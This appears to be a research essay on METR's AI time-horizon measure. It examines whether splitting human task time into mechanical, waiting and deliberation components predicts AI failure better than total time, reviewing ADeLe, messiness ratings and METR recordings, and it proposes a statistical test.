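The flat region also matters little for today's AI systems. Most of the improvement in prediction came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curved and straight versions nearly coincide. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores and plotted them against METR's horizons, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how capable AI systems have become, even where its values in minutes are misleading.

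Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Moss (2026) estimated in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. For a task two standard deviations harder, the factor is about 22.

The mix of mechanical and deliberative work could explain much of this spread only if it varied enormously between tasks. With the illustrative rates, a purely deliberative task is as hard as a purely mechanical one 20 times as long. Even if half of METR's tasks were purely mechanical and half purely deliberative, the standard deviation would be a factor of about 4.5, slightly less than the spread Moss found. Real tasks surely differ less than that, so either deliberation is much more than 20 times as risky as mechanical work or most of the spread has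 other causes.

Error in the human times is one such cause. A statistician who works with METR commented that Moss's figure includes tasks nobody had timed, whose estimated lengths are often far off. The statistician's own model treated those tasks separately and produced 80% horizons for the leading AI systems about twice as long as METR's.

Moss's 80% horizons, by contrast, were much shorter. He distinguished between a task of average difficulty for its length and a task picked at random from those of the same length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for randomly picked ones, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. Moss first wrote that METR's 15-minute estimate was for tasks of average difficulty. METR staff replied that it is closer to an estimate for randomly picked tasks, since METR fits its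 curve to every task, and Moss agreed that he had described it wrongly.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide more evidence of lasting differences between tasks. If an AI system has a 50% chance of success on every task of a certain length, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it instead always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if only human time mattered. Differences in composition would produce this kind of agreement, but so would differences in how familiar the AI system is with the subject.

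Zhao used this agreement to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. For all five leading systems in METR's original data, the results suggested that the rate rises, the opposite of what Ord had concluded in February. In the enlarged suite, nine of the ten leading systems showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao included only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao adds that even a clear result could instead mean that AI difficulty grows faster than human time from one task to the next.

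The method also assumes that the mix of tasks doesn't change with length in a way that affects the estimate. In a constructed example where the mix did change, a true value of 0.5 was estimated as 0.70 or 0.32, depending on the direction of the change. A change in the share of deliberation could therefore create or hide a rising failure rate. Zhao suggests running the same task repeatedly at each of several lengths, for instance by stopping it at different points.

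*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for properties that make tasks easier or harder for AI than their human time suggests. GPT-5.4 graded METR's longer tasks on about 25 properties, such as whether the agent can check its score with little effort and whether the work divides into short pieces. The analysis compared these grades with how far four AI systems' success rates were above or below METR's curve. Almost none of the properties made a clear difference. Whether known approaches are enough to solve the task was the only one that was statistically significant in the expected direction, and only barely, on one of three measures.

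One AI model gave all the grades, and most were yes-or-no answers, so the analysis could have missed real effects. None of the properties measured the share of time a person spends typing, waiting or thinking. The closest was whether the longest subtask takes less than 5% of the total time, which describes how a task divides into pieces but not what a person does in each piece.

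## Whether separated time predicts AI failure better than total time

No published study appears to have measured the mechanical, waiting and deliberation time of a set of tasks and then checked which of the three best predicts AI failure. Some researchers have done something similar by testing whether a task's other features help predict failure once its length is known. How much those features could help depends on how well total time predicts failure by itself.

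### How well total time does in METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the AI models they tested. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in this average between tasks (R² = 0.80, though a chart in the same paper gives 0.83). That seems to leave little for the mix of mechanical and cognitive time to explain.

But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and over such a range even a crude measure of size would do well. Every model is better at picking out a shell script than at writing custom graphics-chip code. An informal recalculation from METR's data gives much lower values within each of the suite's three collections:

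| Collection | Human times | R² within the collection | R² expected from the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short software actions (66 tasks) | 1 to 30 seconds | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| HCAST, mostly longer software tasks (97 tasks) | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (7 tasks) | All about 8 hours | 0.01 | About 0 |

The last column assumes that each doubling of human time matters as much within a collection as in the whole suite, and that tasks scatter just as widely around the trend. If a collection covers a fraction k of the suite's range on the logarithmic scale, its R² should then be

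$$R^2_{\text{part}} = \frac{k^2R^2}{k^2R^2 + (1 - R^2)}$$

where R² is the value of 0.80 for the whole suite. The fraction k is 0.29 for the short actions and 0.65 for HCAST.

The low values for the short actions and RE-Bench are therefore not evidence against human time as a predictor. RE-Bench's seven tasks all take eight hours, so they can't be used to test whether length matters. In HCAST, though, human time predicts less well than its range would suggest and leaves about half of the variation unexplained. HCAST also contains most of the tasks long enough to challenge recent AI systems.

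The HCAST value falls further, to 0.41, without the 21 tasks with estimated human times. Those tasks may include many of the longest, so dropping them would narrow the range of times again. The estimators may also have assigned more time to tasks that looked hard for AI, which would make human time seem a better predictor than it is.

Only some of the unexplained variation is chance. Kwa and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each model did on each task than human time predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, compared with 0.71 for the raw success rates, so the models tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks. If one property of the tasks caused this and affected every model equally, it would account for about 38% of each model's unexplained variation. Time composition is one of many properties that could have this effect.

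Task length can also fail to predict AI success over a wider range. SWE-Lancer is a collection of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with real payments, which should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and AI success, and he doesn't know why.

### Ratings of what a question demands

The most thorough test of other features is the ADeLe study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which uses short questions instead of long tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, using a written guide with examples for every level.

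Eleven of the demands are cognitive, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are Volume and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the question without interruptions. Amalgamation, such as asking for ten simple additions instead of one, raises a question's Volume but not its demand for quantitative reasoning. Volume combines reading, writing and thinking time, so it measures total time rather than mechanical time. The study can therefore show whether the kind of thinking matters in addition to length, but it can't compare a minute of reading with a minute of thought.

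Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models, from the very weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from the ratings which questions the model would answer correctly. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above one it got wrong. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

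The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. In the last two columns, the predictor had seen no questions from the same task or the same benchmark.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Only atypicality, unguessability and Volume | 74% | 70% | 64% |
| All except those three | 83% | 80% | 73% |
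| The six most important | 81% | 78% | 74% |

Adding the cognitive and knowledge ratings to atypicality, unguessability and Volume improves the predictions by 10 or 11 points. Adding those three to the cognitive and knowledge ratings improves the predictions by less than two points. So a question's length seems to add very little if a predictor already has ratings of the reasoning and knowledge the question requires.

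This doesn't make length irrelevant, because the forest can recover much of the missing information about length from the other ratings. Volume is highly correlated with many of the other demands, since questions that need more reasoning usually take longer. None of these comparisons isolates Volume, so the 74% in the second row may be due more to how easy a question is to guess than to how long it takes.

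Zhou and colleagues also shuffled each rating among the questions and measured how much worse the predictions became. Six ratings mattered most: judging what one does and doesn't know, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, forming new concepts, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. Volume was not among the six, but shuffling tends to understate the importance of a rating that overlaps with others, as Volume does with many.

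The individual results suggest that the kind of thinking a task requires matters more for models that reason before they answer. On familiar tasks, the cognitive and knowledge ratings added 10 to 13 points for the six reasoning models, but only 6 to 8 for the seven models that had been trained to follow instructions but didn't reason at length. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings also added about 11 points for the two weakest models, which had neither kind of training. All of these models are old by now, but the leading systems of 2026 also reason before answering.

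### Why ADeLe doesn't settle the question

GPT-4o produced the ADeLe Volume ratings by estimating time from the text of each question, without any timings of people. Across the demands, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on, but those people were also estimating. If GPT-4o tends to give high ratings on every demand to questions that look hard, Volume will seem to overlap with reasoning more than measured time would.

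The questions are also short texts, mostly from exams and similar benchmarks. As with METR's short software actions, the narrow range of lengths makes any effect of time harder to detect. None of the questions requires hours of work with a computer, and Volume might matter much more in a task that does, such as a four-hour repair.

The 2026 follow-ups don't fill these gaps. In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, progress on Volume is nearly linear over time. Volume is a logarithmic scale, so linear progress means exponential growth in the length of question that models can handle, in line with METR's trend. The analysis has no questions rated above level 5, no tools or long tasks, and no Claude models. It tracks progress on each demand separately, so it doesn't show which demand best predicts failure.

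*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) ties the levels on all 18 scales, including Volume, to results from human tests such as the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. The method starts with the share of people who answer each question correctly, which a language model extrapolates to the world's population. This makes the levels easier to compare between scales, but it doesn't check the Volume ratings against measured times.

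Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, apply a similar method to jobs. They drew up a new list of 18 capabilities, estimated six AI systems' levels on them, and asked 410 employees how important each capability was for their work. A company might use the resulting scores to choose where to try AI first, but the scores don't predict whether a system will complete a particular task, and they include no measure of time.

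### Ratings of how messy a task is

METR has run a similar test on its own tasks, which are much longer. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that often make real work harder than a benchmark. These include whether an early mistake can permanently lower the score, whether the environment changes while the agent works, and whether the agent lacks an easy way to check its answer. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, giving each task a messiness score from 0 to 16.

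The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. By their estimate, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI systems did worse on messier HCAST tasks than human time predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained 25% of the variation that human time did not. With o3's slope in METR's formula, a drop from 50% to 42% is equivalent to making the task about one and a half times as long, and a four-point difference in messiness is equivalent to making it about six times as long.

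With 16 features and only 97 tasks, even meaningless labels would match some of the results by chance. If Kwa and colleagues had fitted a separate weight for each feature, 16 random labels would have explained about a sixth of the remaining variation on average. But they added the features into one score, and a single random score would explain only about 1%, so chance is unlikely to account for most of the 25%.

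The choice of features is a bigger concern. Kwa and colleagues picked features they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so the effect may be weaker for models released much earlier or later. For example, the analysis in which GPT-5.4 graded about 25 properties of METR's tasks covered more recent systems and found almost no clear effects. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks are messy, so the effects of messiness and length are hard to separate.

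None of the 16 features measures a share of task time. A novel situation probably requires extra deliberation, but a limit on the number of guesses can make a task riskier without making it longer. The result is good evidence that something besides length makes tasks harder for AI, but it doesn't show that deliberation is the cause.

Messiness also made no visible difference to the rate of progress. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the less messy half. A feature can therefore help predict which tasks an AI system will fail without changing the trend. The split between mechanical and cognitive time would also leave the trend unchanged if it were stable.

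### What METR's recordings already show

METR records the screens and voices of the people it times on HCAST tasks, mainly to catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of these recordings and noted how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between 25% and 75% of the time. People also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves how to do things like redirect network traffic between two ports.

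These percentages suggest that tasks of the same length can differ a lot in how much time goes to the actual problem. If two tasks each take ten minutes, one may contain two and a half minutes of that work and the other seven and a half. If only that work affected AI success, then with o3's slope the threefold difference would change the odds of success by a factor of about 2.6. A system with a 50% chance on the task with more of that work would have a 72% chance on the other.

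Kwa and colleagues also ran a small experiment that changed the search time in one task. The task was to find a fact in a collection of documents, such as how many tasks the best agent completed according to "the AR report". In the altered version, the folders had random numbers as names, the files had names like "final", and the instructions no longer mentioned the report.

People took 53 minutes on the altered version, compared with 24 minutes on the original. The success rate of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, rose from 34% on the original to 50% on the altered version. With o3's slope, METR's formula predicts that such an increase in human time would lower o1's success rate to 21%.

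The rise most likely happened because the original instructions gave the wrong name for the document, which was actually called "ARA report". o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely, so the experiment changed more than the amount of searching. It also covered only one task, with about a hundred runs across the two versions, so the rise could be chance. But the extra 29 minutes, which people presumably spent mostly opening and scanning files, didn't produce the expected fall.

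### A direct test

METR's recordings could support a much better test. Analysts would label how each successful person spent their time and average the results for each task. This gives every task i a mechanical time M, a waiting time W and a deliberation time C. They would then fit this version of METR's formula to the results of each AI system j:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \ln\left(C_i + rM_i + sW_i\right)$$

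Here p is the chance of success, and α and β describe the AI system. The numbers r and s, which are the same for every task, convert mechanical and waiting minutes into equivalent deliberation minutes. If both equal 1, the sum in brackets is total time and the formula is METR's own. The comparison is therefore between METR's formula and one that estimates r and s from the data.

Suppose the estimates are 0.05 for r and zero for s. The clerk's hour, with 50 mechanical minutes and 5 of deliberation, counts as 7.5 minutes. The technician's hour, with 10 mechanical minutes and 40 of deliberation, counts as 40.5. With a slope of 0.86, a system that has a 50% chance of finishing the technician's job has an 81% chance of finishing the clerk's. A prediction based on total time might be 63% for both jobs.

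A suitable score for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, so lower is better. If the system finishes the clerk's job and fails the technician's, the separated prediction scores an average of 0.45 and the total-time prediction scores 0.73. If the reverse happens, the separated prediction scores 1.18, which is worse than the total-time prediction, because it assigned a high probability to the system finishing the clerk's job.

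The test should compare predictions on tasks not used in the fitting. Many HCAST tasks are variants of each other, such as making a small crossword and a larger one, so the analysts should leave out a whole family of variants at a time. The 97 tasks in the original suite belong to 46 families.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to predict AI success directly from a question's text. It matched the ADeLe ratings on familiar tasks, at 84%, but on new benchmarks it scored 69% and the ratings scored 75%. A simpler predictor based on the words in each question fell from 81% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

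The analysts could also use Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty estimates as the outcome, since these combine the results of many AI systems into one number per task. Whichever outcome they use, they should also test active time by setting s to zero and r to 1. Otherwise, an improvement that comes only from removing waiting time might look like evidence for separating typing from thought.

### How to interpret the result

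If r is well below 1 and the predictions improve on new task families, a minute of deliberation adds more to AI's risk of failure than a minute of mechanical work. METR could then report horizons in deliberation-equivalent minutes. Plotting these against total time would also show whether the mix of deliberation and mechanical work changes with task length, and therefore whether it distorts the horizon trend.

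An r above 1 would mean that mechanical minutes are riskier than cognitive ones. This is quite possible for tasks that are long because they combine many smaller ones, or for screen work like that in OSWorld 2.0. METR's suite includes hardly any such screen work, so a low r there wouldn't rule out a high r in an office job, and it would be a mistake to use one suite's value as a general conversion rate.

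For waiting, an s near zero would support using active time. A positive s would suggest that waiting makes tasks harder, perhaps because results arrive slowly. METR's tasks probably contain too little waiting to estimate s well, so the analysts might have to assume a value.

If separated time predicts AI failure no better than total time, the result would be harder to interpret. Typing and thinking might be equally risky, but the tasks could also have similar mixes of typing and thinking, or the labels could be poor. The uncertainty in r helps to distinguish these cases. An interval from 0.8 to 1.2 would be good evidence that separation adds little, while an interval from 0.05 to 3 would be almost no evidence either way.

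Even a clear improvement in prediction wouldn't prove that deliberation causes failure. Tasks that require a lot of deliberation may also have unfamiliar subjects or few ways to check an answer. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one component at a time. For example, METR could take a repair task, add forty settings that people must re-enter by hand, leave the fault the same, and time new people on both versions. This would be a cleaner version of the file-name experiment because the instructions about the fault would stay the same.

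### Cost, disagreement and small samples

The analysts need only the share of time in each category, so they could label 100 random moments from each recording instead of every second. For a share of around 50%, this gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful attempts at the longer tasks, so this would require 28,600 labels. At half a minute per label, the work would take one person about 240 hours, or six working weeks, and a second person would need the same amount of time to check it.

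The two people will often disagree about whether someone staring at a log file is reading or thinking. If their disagreements are random, composition will look less important than it is. For example, if composition explains 20% of the variation that total time leaves unexplained, but only 60% of the variation in the labelled shares is real, the analysis would find about 12%.

Systematic errors are worse, because more labelling doesn't reduce them. If both analysts count every pause as deliberation, they will agree almost perfectly and still be wrong whenever the person was waiting or looking at a phone. When activities overlap, they could run the test twice, counting the overlap first as mechanical time and then as deliberation. A result that holds in only one of the two tests would be weak.

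An AI model could do the labelling much more cheaply. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to rate the demands of questions that test language models may be circular, though they think detailed instructions written by people partly solve this. The risk seems greater here, because a model might label as deliberation the steps it finds hard. The labeller should at least not see how AI systems did on the task, and people should check a sample of its labels.

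The small number of tasks is the hardest problem to fix. METR's enlarged suite has roughly 90 longer tasks with a measured human time, excluding RE-Bench, where everyone had a fixed eight hours. Running the AI systems more often doesn't increase this number. Kwa writes in a note for METR that there are too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and r and s already make two.

A rough calculation suggests that 90 tasks might be just enough. It assumes that deliberation typically takes half the time, that two thirds of the tasks have a deliberation share between 30% and 82%, and that only deliberation matters for AI. The split between deliberation and mechanical work would then explain about 10% of the spread in difficulty that Moss estimated for tasks of the same length. A standard significance test on 90 tasks would detect such an effect 88% of the time with perfect labels,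 but only 66% of the time if 60% of the variation in the labels is real. If the shares vary less than this, or if mechanical work matters too, the test could easily miss a real effect.

More detailed labels could increase overfitting. METR's recordings of open-source developers had 27 categories. If analysts used the shares of all 27 as separate variables, even random numbers in their place would explain nearly 30% of the remaining variation among 90 tasks. Analysts should therefore choose the three components and their labelling rules before looking at the AI results. They could also repeatedly shuffle the compositions among tasks of similar length and refit the formula. If shuffled compositions often predict as well as the real ones, the apparent improvement is probably noise.

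The test also needs tasks that AI systems sometimes fail, but the newest systems complete most of METR's suite. The analysts could use results from older systems, but the answer might not apply to current ones. The much longer tasks in the November 2026 update would be more informative. However, METR has only estimated how long they take people, so there may be no recordings to label.

Researchers could begin more cheaply with ADeLe's questions. They could time a few people on a thousand of the 16,108 questions, calculate reading time from the number of words, and subtract it from the total to get a rough thinking time. They could then check whether thinking time or total time better predicts the existing results of the 15 models, with ten times as many items as METR has. The answer would apply only to short questions, where typing and searching take almost no time.
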